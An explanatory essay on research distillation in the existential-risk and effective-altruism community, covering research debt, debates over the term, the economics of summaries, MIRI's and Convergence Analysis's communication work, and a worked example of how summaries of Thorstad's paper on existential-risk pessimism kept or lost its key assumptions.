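# Research Distillation in the Existential-Risk Community: Turning Technical Work into Accessible Summaries

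## What is research distillation?

Research distillation means reworking existing research to make it easier to understand, often by finding new examples, structure or notation. A distiller is someone whose main task is distillation. Organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future pay for many forms of this work, including half-page summaries of papers, question-and-answer sites, videos and policy briefs. Policy briefs are documents of a few pages that give officials a finding and its implications for a decision. The term "research distillation" comes from a 2017 essay on the state of research in fields such as mathematics and machine learning, and it took about five years to catch on among people who work on existential risk.

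### The research and why outsiders struggle with it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

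Longtermism is a separate idea, though the same people often hold both. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it roughly as the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the stronger claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Thornley gives the core of their argument in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The expected number of future lives is enormous (at least 10<sup>24</sup>, on their estimate), and we can act now in ways that predictably make the far future better.

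The research behind these views comes from several disciplines, each difficult for outsiders in a different way. Moral philosophers use terms with exact technical meanings. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests that the best definition based on expected value involves "imaging" one's evidential probabilities on an event, which few people outside formal decision theory could paraphrase. In economics, small differences in assumptions have large effects over very long periods. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford gives the example of a dollar that grows at 5% a year and becomes $17,000 in 200 years; at 4% it would become about $2,550. Estimates of existential risk look precise but rest on little hard evidence. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a more sceptical method could turn Ord's one-in-six chance of catastrophe in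 the next century into one in 1,000. AI alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is often presented as mathematics with no stated purpose. Governance research draws on law, political science and forecasting, and most readers don't know the vocabulary of all three.

### Olah and Carter's account of research debt

The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah and the designer Shan Carter set out the idea in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay for *Distill*, then a new online journal for explanations and interactive articles. The essay's central term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers take on when they write code in a way that saves time now and causes trouble later. Olah and Carter argue that researchers do the same when they publish an idea in its first rough form and move on, leaving everyone who wants to build on it to struggle to understand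 it. They compare learning a field to climbing a mountain, and say that people take the difficulty of the climb as a mark of how much the field has achieved, when much of that difficulty exists only because nobody built a path.

The comparison with software is imperfect because a software team usually has to deal with the consequences of its own shortcuts, whereas when a researcher leaves an idea unexplained, strangers do most of the extra work of understanding it.

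Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt, which the forum LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reproduces in full. The first is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and readers are so used to this that they no longer notice. The second is undigested ideas, which nobody has yet worked on long enough to find the right analogies and language. The third is bad abstractions and notation, where a field keeps the first formalism anyone developed. For example, physicists call an object with extra electrons negative, and some mathematicians complain that "pi is wrong" because formulas would be simpler with a circle constant of 2π. The fourth is noise. Researchers publish so much, and explain so little of it well, that even getting a one-sentence account of a paper takes a lot of effort. Olah and Carter think noise is the main way experts experience the debt.

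All four concern what Olah and Carter call interpretive labour, the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another. The explainer and the reader share this effort, so the less the explainer does, the more every reader has to do, and the total grows with the number of readers. Research debt is the interpretive labour that nobody has done. Olah and Carter accept publishing rough ideas as a natural early stage, but they complain that researchers so often stop there.

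They make two further claims that distinguish distillation from tidying up prose. The first is that a good explanation often transforms the idea. Arabic numerals, for example, expressed the same quantities as Roman numerals but made long multiplication on paper practical. The second is that such refinement can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery. If so, a field cannot clear its debt by asking one person to write a textbook, because that person would have too little energy for each idea, or by handing the job to people who know the subject less well.

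Olah and Carter argue from experience and offer no measurements. Some evidence on the second claim came from their own journal. Distill (2021), in *Distill Hiatus*, reported that volunteer editors had put more than 50 hours into some early submissions, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. The editors had also given up the journal's theory of change, which was that a real journal would earn academic credit for explanations and authors would then write more of them. They now thought that the main bottleneck was the effort involved and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill. This supports the claim that distillation is hard. It is weaker evidence for the claim about understanding, since much of the editors' time went on diagrams and writing style, and interactive articles are especially laborious to make.

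### How the word reached the existential-risk community

LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and AI where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. Its members cared about explanation long before they had the word "distillation" for it. A 2011 post called "Great Explanations" has 115 comments. A July 2018 post linking to Olah and Carter's essay drew two. By August 2020 the forum had a page collecting posts on distillation, which quotes the essay at length but opens with a looser definition, "the process of taking a complex subject, and making it easier to understand". This definition leaves out transformation, so it also covers an ordinary school lesson.

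The term caught on in 2022. In March, Lizka's *Distillation and research debt* brought it to the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Lizka argued that research on which policies prevent the spread of disease may be useless unless policymakers understand it. In April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted *Call For Distillers* (2022) on LessWrong. Wentworth wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible, and that a good explanation takes a lot of work even from those who are reasonably good at it. He gave an example from his own work, a result whose rough mathematics he had worked out about two months before he could publish a decent explanation of it. He still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

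Wentworth wanted people who could work out what someone else's mathematics means intuitively and why it matters, and then explain both clearly. He treated this as a job that a person could do independently or attached to a research team. His emphasis differed from that of Olah and Carter, who had asked above all that researchers recognise distillation as a real contribution to research.

Within weeks, the student group EA UC Berkeley took up the call and announced a contest with a top prize of $2,500. Its *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) contains one of the more demanding definitions, which requires a distillation to explain the research more clearly and to add an example or application of its own. When a commenter suggested working with *Distill*, another reader replied that the journal had never been about distillation in this sense, only about high-quality presentation. By August,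 *Another call for EA distillers* (2022) was asking for someone to summarise the important ideas of effective altruism as a whole, and perhaps to record them as audio or video. In five years, the meaning of "distillation" had shifted from reworking the notation of a science to helping busy people keep up with their reading.

A later reviewer of Wentworth's LessWrong post wrote that what they called a "Distillation Wave" had produced some great results but many disappointing ones, and that they had come to flinch at the word in a title. They explained that writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so a large share came from people who were not yet good at it. They also noticed that the contests had mostly produced distillations, although Wentworth had called for distillers. The vocabulary is now used elsewhere too. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) uses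 "research debt" in a general account of how scientists communicate.

### What distillation is not

Thornley's summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism is a distillation. It follows the paper's argument in about a thousand words and includes the main figures and objections.

A literature review would compare the paper with others on the same question and report where they agree. It has to judge a body of work, whereas a distillation can be about a single proof. The difference is one of degree, since the Berkeley organisers gave preference to entries that drew on several sources.

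Popularisers write for the general public and may leave out whatever would lose those readers. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a trade book on longtermism, is an example of popularisation. A distiller normally explains an idea to readers who will use it, and so has to keep the reasoning. Some work serves both audiences. Wentworth cites Rob Miles, who makes videos on alignment, as a good independent distiller. He says that Miles aims at a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind but has still been useful to people in the field.

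Advocacy tries to persuade the reader to believe or do something. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending on pandemic prevention would lead to around 200 million extra lives in expectation for every $100, and a campaigner for a larger health budget could quote only that figure. Thornley also covers the objection that the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous values, which Greaves and MacAskill themselves count among the most pressing objections. The Berkeley organisers likewise separated advocacy from distillation when they directed short arguments for the importance of AI safety to a different competition.

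Research distillation shares only its name with the machine-learning technique called distillation. Glover (2025) explains in *What Is Model Distillation?* that engineers use the technique to condense the abilities of a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" model. A company might do this to run a chatbot more cheaply, without helping anyone understand a subject better.

A distillation can misrepresent its source. Fidelity is how closely the reader's resulting beliefs match what the original research supports. It depends largely on preserving scope conditions, the assumptions or limits under which a finding holds. Thornley keeps an important one by noting that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on one's moral view, and is much weaker for someone who cares about making lives good but not about making more good lives. Stating that preventing extinction is the overriding priority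 on any moral view would be an overgeneralisation, a broader claim than the original supports.

### The dispute about the word

Several people who replied to Wentworth disliked the term, and their complaints deserve a fuller statement than a comment thread usually gives them.

The simplest objection to the term "distillation" is that it only means writing and teaching. Researchers in every field have to explain their work, and other fields use words like "exposition" and "review" for this. A special word suggests that alignment researchers have discovered a new activity, and it may lead them to neglect what teachers and technical writers learned long ago. It is also jargon, which is awkward in a practice meant to help outsiders. Most of this seems right. Distillation does differ from teaching, because a teacher can see that a student is lost and try again, while a distiller's text or video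 has to work unaided, but "exposition" already covers that. The newer word did have one practical advantage, which was that people could organise around it. Wentworth could tell readers to seek grants as distillers, and students could enter a contest.

A more serious objection is that nobody can cleanly separate distillation from original research. Researchers also work through confusion by reading, though they don't always write up the process. A distiller who examines an argument closely may find that it fails, which is a new result. The objection is strongest in conceptual work, where progress consists of arguments, rejoinders and clarifications, and where restating a position under different assumptions already contributes to the debate. Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) made a version of this point within three months of Olah and Carter's essay, arguing that repeatedly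 going back over known material is itself a valid route to original research. Olah and Carter would find this hard to dispute, since they hold that good explanations transform ideas.

So distillation and original research involve overlapping activities and skills, but they can still be judged by different standards. A distillation has to represent its source accurately, whereas an original paper may be valuable because it departs from all earlier work. A distillation that departs from its source without acknowledgment misleads readers, however good the new idea is.

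The remaining objection is that the metaphor is misleading. Distilling a liquid concentrates it, but a dense proof with hardly a word of English is already about as concentrated as an idea can get. A newcomer needs it expanded, with examples, diagrams and the same point explained again from another angle. An author can often put the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the reader still can't follow because the steps in between are missing. Wentworth's list of what a distiller contributes consists largely of additions, such as motivation, new examples and intended applications. The posts that LessWrong files under the term include both condensed and expanded material. One condenses seven months of AI safety discussion into 17 minutes. Another is a 24-minute introduction to a single line of work, a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism.

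This objection is correct about the metaphor, and it helps make the concept more useful, because Olah and Carter's four forms of debt need different remedies. Noise needs condensing, because readers could understand each paper but don't have time to find the right one. Poor exposition and undigested ideas usually need a longer explanation, and bad notation a replacement. Their claim that distillation demands as much understanding as discovery is most plausible when someone has to digest an idea or rebuild its notation. It is probably too strong for a summary of a month's papers, which requires accuracy and judgment but seldom a new way of thinking about the subject.

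## Why do organisations invest in it?

Explaining a discovery well may take as much work as making it. Defenders of funding this work argue that it saves readers time, helps newcomers reach the research frontier sooner, gets findings to decision-makers, gives a field shared terms, and lets explainers catch mistakes.

### Saving readers' time

Olah and Carter give the most exact of these arguments in *Research Debt*. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* the effort each reader needs and *N* the number of readers, the total effort is *a* + *bN*. An author can usually lower *b* by raising *a*, which is well worth doing when *N* is large. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save nearly 30 hours in total.

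Olah and Carter use the same formula for a group of researchers who all need to follow each other's work. Each member explains their own ideas once but has to understand those of *N* − 1 colleagues, so the group's total effort grows roughly with the square of its size. At some point people give up and specialise. They conclude that the size a field can sustain depends on how its members divide their effort between explaining and understanding.

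Suppose a hard paper takes each reader 6 hours, and someone spends 40 hours writing an explanation that cuts this to 1.5. Each reader saves 4.5 hours, so the explanation saves more time than it took to write once nine people have read it. With 100 readers, the net saving is 410 hours. In general, the break-even audience is the hours spent writing divided by the hours each reader saves.

This calculation assumes that every reader would otherwise have worked through the original, and that the summary gives nobody a false belief they would not have got from the original. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

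| Invented case | Average hours saved per reader | Readers needed to repay 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All would have read the original | 4.5 | 9 |
| Only one in ten would have read it | 0.45 | 89 |
| All would have read it, but the explanation misleads one in ten, at a later cost of 20 hours each | 2.5 | 16 |
| The same, at a later cost of 45 hours each | 0 | No number is enough |

The second case is probably the usual one for a popular summary, and the table overstates its benefit by leaving out the time that new readers spend. Suppose the explanation has 100 readers, of whom ten would have read the paper. Without it, those ten spend 60 hours. With it, the writer and readers together spend 190. The explanation may still be worthwhile, since 90 more people now understand the paper, but its value then depends on what they do with that understanding rather than on hours saved. In the last case,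 the harm from errors exactly cancels the saving. If the harm were any greater, a widely read explanation would do more damage than an obscure one.

The formula also helps explain why organisations pay for this work when authors often don't do it unprompted. The work takes up the author's time and saves time for other people, so an author who counts only their own hours always loses time, while a charity can count the hours saved by others as a benefit. Olah and Carter think the main obstacle is that it isn't worthwhile for researchers to take energy away from new results. They doubt that many good researchers want their work to look difficult.

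### Reaching newcomers and decision-makers

A better explanation saves an established researcher an afternoon, but it can determine how soon a newcomer starts contributing, or whether they join the field at all. Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain, which researchers must finish before they can add new work.

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on existential risk from AI, published a comparison of AI regulation in the United States, China and the European Union, intended as a primer for researchers, policymakers and people new to the subject. According to the think tank, the comparison was its most-read publication of 2024, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, added it to its governance curriculum.

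The argument about decision-makers comes from Lizka's 2022 post on research debt, which describes a chain of steps: someone does good research, the right people understand it, they make better decisions, and the world improves. Lizka admits that this is a simplification and sets aside research whose main benefit is to train the researcher.

Convergence Analysis describes the same problem from the reader's side. A policymaker or chief executive who wants an informed view of AI governance has to work through dozens of scattered sources over many weeks, and few have the time. The hours-saved calculation is least suited to these readers. An official who would never have opened the paper saves no time by reading a summary, but informing that official may matter more than informing a thousand students.

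### Giving a field shared terms

Convergence Analysis says that people who piece together a subject from different sources often come away with very different vocabularies, priorities and areas of knowledge, and then find it hard to agree on which safety proposals are best. A summary that most of them have read gives them common terms.

Some of Convergence's own articles try to supply shared terms. One from March 2024 argues for using "transformative AI" as the milestone in scenario planning, because the literature already defines it well and the term concerns AI's impact on society. Another, from June, names three routes to lasting safety: an international moratorium, oversight by an "AI Leviathan", and "defensive acceleration". Names make such options easier to debate, but whoever chooses them also influences the debate, since a word like "Leviathan" is not a neutral description of a regulator.

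### Finding mistakes while explaining

Olah and Carter say that when we can't explain an idea well, we often don't understand it as well as we could. Trying to explain an idea is therefore a way to test it. Two separate reviews of John Wentworth's alignment research used this method in 2023.

One reviewer reported that Wentworth seemed to change his mind after they reduced an objection to a small example, although the same objection had failed to get through when they put it abstractly. Wentworth had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, and his argument relied on markets passing up certain gains. The reviewer used the smallest case they could find, a market of two traders called Alice and Bob. Alice refuses a deal that would cost her $1 and give Bob $3, and Bob then refuses a deal that would cost him $1 and give Alice $3. Together the deals would have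 left each of them $2 better off. The example makes the flaw easy to see, because two capable traders would accept both deals or agree beforehand to share the proceeds.

The other review, by three researchers, was a long distillation of Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions". The central hypothesis is that many different minds, human and artificial, learn roughly the same concepts. If so, people would find it easier to understand what an AI system is representing. Wentworth had developed the idea over many posts, mostly with informal proofs, and a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. The reviewers separated the hypothesis from a second claim, that these shared concepts consist mathematically of information that many parts of a system carry at once. For example, an observer can work out the speed of a rotating gear from any small patch of it. The reviewers also wrote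 formal proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched.

Doing this exposed gaps. One theorem held only in the limit of infinite distance, but the speed of a gear matters only to someone nearby. Wentworth had also described one claim as basically proven, though the theorems didn't cover its main part, that far-away things have small summaries. He agreed with both criticisms and said he had been "a bit overexcited" about the second. He rejected another criticism, that his definitions depend too much on how one divides a system into variables.

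Wentworth himself privately told the distillers about the most serious error in the write-up: a proof he had mentioned in 2022 was wrong, and he now thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. The distillers, who had set out to criticise the work as well as explain it, made this public. A distiller who trusted the source would have repeated "basically proven" to a larger audience, so an organisation that wants distillation to expose errors has to pay for checking as well as clear writing.

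### MIRI's move from research to communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent most of its history on technical research into how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. In late 2020, it concluded that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI then scaled back its alignment research and in 2023 began moving into communications and governance.

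MIRI explained the change in a 2024 strategy update. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it used communication to support that aim. It considered even this plan very unlikely to work, though less unlikely than any other it knew of.

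These are reasons for advocacy more than for distillation. But the policy also needs explaining, because it depends on an argument that most people have never heard, and MIRI has produced a good deal of explanatory writing. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is a general account of its position that takes 39 minutes to read and has a shorter version. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced general-audience summaries of two of its governance papers, one comparing four scenarios for governing AI and the other setting out a sample treaty. MIRI's governance team had also written six new workshop papers and published a summary of each.

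MIRI's 2026 budget shows how far its priorities have moved. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Most of its governance work falls under research, and only a small amount of technical alignment work continues. In late 2024 MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for the new work. They largely did. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports $3.4 million raised against a target of $6 million, with returning donors giving 62% of the individual donations. Later gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

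Donors' confidence does not show that the communication works. According to MIRI, members of Congress told it that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a valuable impact on their thinking, but MIRI also said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. It was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication succeed.

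Some of MIRI's newer work contains little research to explain. AI StopWatch, its daily news service, covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes this will make newcomers more open to its views on long-term risk. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement doesn't define superintelligence or argue why it is a threat, so viewers have to visit a website for the argument. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. Both may be right, since an advertisement can succeed as campaigning without explaining anything.

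### Convergence Analysis's three programmes

Convergence Analysis added communication to its research when it launched as a think tank in 2024, after several years as a looser collaboration. It set up programmes for scenario research, governance recommendations and public awareness, which correspond to three steps in its theory of change: understand the problem, describe concretely what people can do about it, and spread that information "widely and precisely".

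Convergence Analysis's review of 2024 lists a lot of work for nine people and a budget of $950,000. The organisation counted 20 articles, more than 470 pages of scenario and governance research, and an Oxford handbook of AI governance with 49 chapters. To raise awareness, it produced 23 podcast episodes, two introductory university courses and *Building a God*, a book for general readers that came out in January 2025. Its TikTok videos had 184,000 views, but its newsletter gained only a little over 200 subscriptions, so very few viewers can have gone on to read more. The strongest result in the review is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopted some of Convergence's language. The governance programme achieved this through direct consultation, so it is not evidence that the videos were valuable.

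Early in 2025, Convergence Analysis published several more long works, including a 171-page report on how transformative AI might arrive by 2035 and a paper against a national race to superintelligence, which had over 400 downloads in its first month. By March, however, the organisation had money only until June and needed another $440,000 to reach the end of the year. A communications director was first on its list of desired hires. It said that its researchers were already productive and that a specialist would increase the effect of what they wrote.

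### Could the same people do something better?

The main objection to paying for distillation is that anyone who can do it well could be producing new results instead. This objection is harder to answer if distillation is as demanding as Olah and Carter believe.

In the invented example, if all 100 readers are researchers who would have read the paper anyway, 40 hours of writing frees 450 hours of research. The distiller should have done original work only if an hour of their research is worth more than 11 hours of their readers'. That may be true of a few exceptional people. With 15 readers, though, the threshold falls to less than two hours, and the objection often holds.

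Another reason, suggested by one of the three researchers who wrote up natural abstractions, is that researchers tend to write best for people who think as they do. Even a well-written paper may therefore need a second version by someone with a different style. The same researcher thought a good compromise between styles was often possible, which limits how much a second version adds.

MIRI said it was giving up very little, because it no longer expected its alignment research to succeed in time. If that forecast was right, MIRI lost little by moving people off research, but it doesn't follow that communication was the best use of them. Someone at MIRI made this point in a dissenting note in the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term. This person saw more need for stronger technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators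 and AI companies than for philosophical arguments aimed at the public. This is persuasive, since an organisation that only explains will eventually run out of its own findings. MIRI has partly followed the advice by keeping a research team, which now works on governance.

A different objection is that some research has too few users to justify a summary. The natural abstractions write-up may be an example. One of its writers later judged it a very good summary and critique but was less sure that it had been useful, mainly because people were by then discussing the topic much less. Nobody could have been certain of that decline beforehand, and a distiller always has to guess at the audience.

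It makes sense to match the effort put into a summary to its likely audience. In the invented example, a rough summary that takes 5 hours to write and saves each reader 2 hours saves more time than it takes to write once three people have read it. The Global Priorities Institute's short summaries of its papers are closer to this low-effort approach than a long technical write-up is.

A small audience can also justify a large effort if it includes the people who will make a decision, though the benefit then depends on what they decide. Convergence Analysis's work on registering AI chips led to a joint proposal with researchers from three other policy organisations. The proposal needed only a handful of readers in Congress. Convergence reports that it reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 and then stalled.

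## How does a technical paper become a short summary?

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute posted full papers and official summaries of about a thousand words, and a volunteer wrote versions that take a minute or two to read. One of the papers, by the philosopher David Thorstad, centres on a short mathematical argument, so readers can check exactly what the shorter versions kept.

### The institute and its summaries

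The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers worked on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do as much good as possible, at first in philosophy and economics and later in psychology too. They wrote or edited five books, including MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and published journal articles on subjects from population ethics to animal welfare. The institute also ran a series of working papers (papers released before journal publication), including some by outside authors.

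In its plans for 2022, the institute warned that its research might become too "ivory-tower", meaning that academic concerns would crowd out the concerns of people deciding where money and effort should go. It planned more direct conversations between its researchers and these decision-makers, and a website with concise, accessible summaries of its most important working papers. The institute expected much of its influence to come through the effective altruism community, where it also found recruits, so it had fairly committed readers in mind.

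The Global Priorities Institute's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* eventually covered 18 papers, all in philosophy. Several summaries open with a situation the reader can picture. One is about fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a near-certain good. It begins with a donor who can give £1,500 either to a charity that distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life, or to one that hopes to simulate brains on computers and will almost certainly fail.

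The institute had people summarize papers they had not written. Thornley's summary of the strong longtermism paper was one of the 18, and Riley Harris summarized Thorstad's paper. Harris, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as rileyharris, once listed eight papers whose summaries were in progress, and six of them now have summaries on the institute's site. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this area, recommended a $65,000 grant to Harris for a blog on the same kind of research.

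### Malde's "bottom lines"

In *Mini summaries of GPI papers* (November 2022), Jack Malde argued that even the institute's official summaries were long enough to put some readers off, took a lot of time to produce, and were not all in one place. A commenter lent some support to the concern about length, saying they had wanted to read the institute's papers but had never opened one because they looked "big and academic at first glance".

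Malde covered five papers, not including Thorstad's. Each entry has a "bottom line" of one to three sentences and then a "brief summary" of several short paragraphs. Readers with very little time could read only the bottom lines. Malde's summary of a paper by Christian Tarsney shows how the format works.

Tarsney considers whether the far future is too unpredictable to improve on purpose. Malde concludes that longtermism holds up well for people who accept expected value theory, which weights each outcome by its probability, and who don't mind acting on very small probabilities. For people who do mind, the challenge "seems fairly serious". The longer version explains where the small probabilities come from. In one of Tarsney's models, humanity spreads to other star systems, so a lasting improvement made today affects a huge civilisation. In another, humanity stays in this solar system and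 stops growing, and long-term projects beat short-term ones only if later events are implausibly unlikely to undo them. Settlement may dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it very improbable, because so much is at stake if it happens.

Malde made a good choice in leaving both models out of the bottom line and keeping the condition that decides the answer. Malde did not always choose as well. The bottom line for strong longtermism is that the future could be vast and we can influence it, which suggests that the view is true. A reader who stops there misses the objection about tiny probabilities, which appears only several paragraphs later.

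Another volunteer later wrote longer summaries of papers that the institute seemed not to have summarized. *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries* collects nine of them. Its compiler knew of no other summaries of these papers, but Malde had already summarized one, and two are now on the institute's own list.

### The argument in Thorstad's paper

Many philosophers believe both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the first belief usually counts against the second, although it is natural to think that the first supports the second.

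Thorstad starts from a simple model due to Toby Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and *r* the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Both stay the same for ever, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century only by surviving it, which has probability 1 − *r*, so the century's expected value is (1 − *r*)*v*. To get the value of the next century, humanity has to survive twice, so that century contributes (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>*v*. The whole future is therefore worth

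V = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The last expression has a short derivation. If humanity survives this century, it has gained *v* and faces the same future as before, which is worth V. So V = (1 − *r*)(*v* + V), and solving for V gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century.

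Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings *v* + V, which works out at *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out because a proportional cut removes more risk when the risk is high, but the future it protects is shorter, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. With a risk of *r* = 0.2 and a proportional cut of *f* = 0.1, the chance of survival rises from 0.80 to 0.82. Since survival is worth 5*v*, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*. Removing this century's risk altogether would add only *v*. Most real projects would reduce the risk by a far smaller fraction, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than cutting the risk by one trillionth.

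Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, the same 10% cut is worth 0.5*v*, and if it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. These gains become large only when the risk is low. At 0.2% per century, they are 50*v* and 49,950*v*. Lasting effects help less than one might expect. A permanent 10% cut to a 20% risk adds five-ninths of *v*, and a permanent 90% cut adds only 45*v*.

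### Changing one assumption

Cutting this century's risk adds far more value if the risk is lower in later centuries. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards, with everything else as in the simple model. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/0.001, or 1,000*v*. The future is worth 0.80 × 1,000*v* = 800*v* before the cut and 0.82 × 1,000*v* = 820*v* after it. The cut therefore adds 20*v*, which is 200 times the 0.1*v* it added in the simple model.

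The argument also changes direction. If *s* is the later risk, the gain is *frv*/*s*, so the present risk no longer cancels out. With a risk of 2% this century instead of 20%, a 10% cut would add only 2*v*. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore have more reason to reduce the risk, as most of them already believed.

Thorstad uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall. This hypothesis helps the case for reducing risk only if the dangerous period is short. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in risk this century if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. The one-century figure follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own.

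| Length of the dangerous period | Value of a 10% cut this century |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20*v* |
| 2 centuries | 16*v* |
| 5 centuries | 8.3*v* |
| 10 centuries | 2.8*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.4*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* |

The later risk also has to be very low. Cutting the risk in a single dangerous century is worth 2*v* if later risk is 1% per century, and 20,000*v* if it is one in a million. Even 20,000*v* is perhaps not astronomical, so defenders of the astronomical claim need to assume either that later risk is lower still or that the value of each century grows.

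Much of the paper therefore concerns whether the risk will fall quickly. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity may become wiser, for example by becoming more united. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, uniting the world would multiply the population its government cares about by only 20, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor. The second is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. The third is that settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one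 in six for existential risk as a whole, so removing it would hardly change the total.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. He says this raises too many questions for one paper.

### What the shorter versions keep

The simple result depends on three assumptions: the risk is constant, each century has the same value, and the action affects only one century. Relaxing any of them changes the numbers, but only relaxing the first can reverse Thorstad's main conclusion in the way just described.

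Thorstad's abstract states the main claim clearly, but it mentions "a range of assumptions" without listing them. It also says that the best way to escape the conclusion depends on a questionable empirical assumption, which it doesn't name. The abstract of an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), is better because it names this assumption, the time of perils hypothesis.

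Harris's *Summary: High risk, low reward* (2023) states the main claim in the first paragraph and uses no formulas. It explains what happens when actions have lasting effects or centuries grow in value, so readers can infer that the simple model excludes both. It doesn't list constant risk as an assumption, but a section on the time of perils explains what would happen if the risk fell.

When Harris posted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, an automatic tool added a one-sentence version underneath. According to this sentence, the paper "challenges the view that reducing existential risk should be an overwhelming priority", and the view is right only under a "time of perils" assumption that seems unlikely.

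| | Abstract | Harris's summary | Automatic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk weakens the case for reducing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constant risk | No | Only by discussing the exception | Names the exception without explaining it |
| Constant value per century | No | Yes, by discussing growth | No |
| Effect lasting one century | No | Yes, by discussing lasting effects | No |

The automatic sentence omits the paper's surprising claim that warnings about high risk can undermine the case they are meant to support. A reader would probably take it for an ordinary argument that other causes matter too. But the sentence does include the most important exception, which the much longer abstract only hints at, so a summary's length is a poor guide to which conditions it includes.

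Harris's summary also changes the exception. Harris defines the time of perils as a short period of high risk followed by very low risk, with each century more valuable than the last, but Thorstad's definition doesn't include growing value. Harris calls this a stronger assumption that combines all the earlier ones, including lasting effects. A forum commenter called Larks rightly questioned this. In the calculation above, a cut that affects only one century is worth 20*v* without any growth.

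Harris's summary also describes the dangerous period too loosely, as lasting less than 50 centuries with a later risk of less than 1%. Thorstad uses those figures to mark the point where the case becomes hopeless. A dangerous period of 20 centuries fits Harris's description, but the value of the cut is then only 0.4*v*, as shown in the table above.

### The steps from paper to summary

A distiller can avoid most of these problems by first finding the paper's claim and what it depends on, then deciding who the summary is for and building an example. After that, the distiller writes the summary, keeping the conditions that could reverse the conclusion, asks the author to check it, and links to the source.

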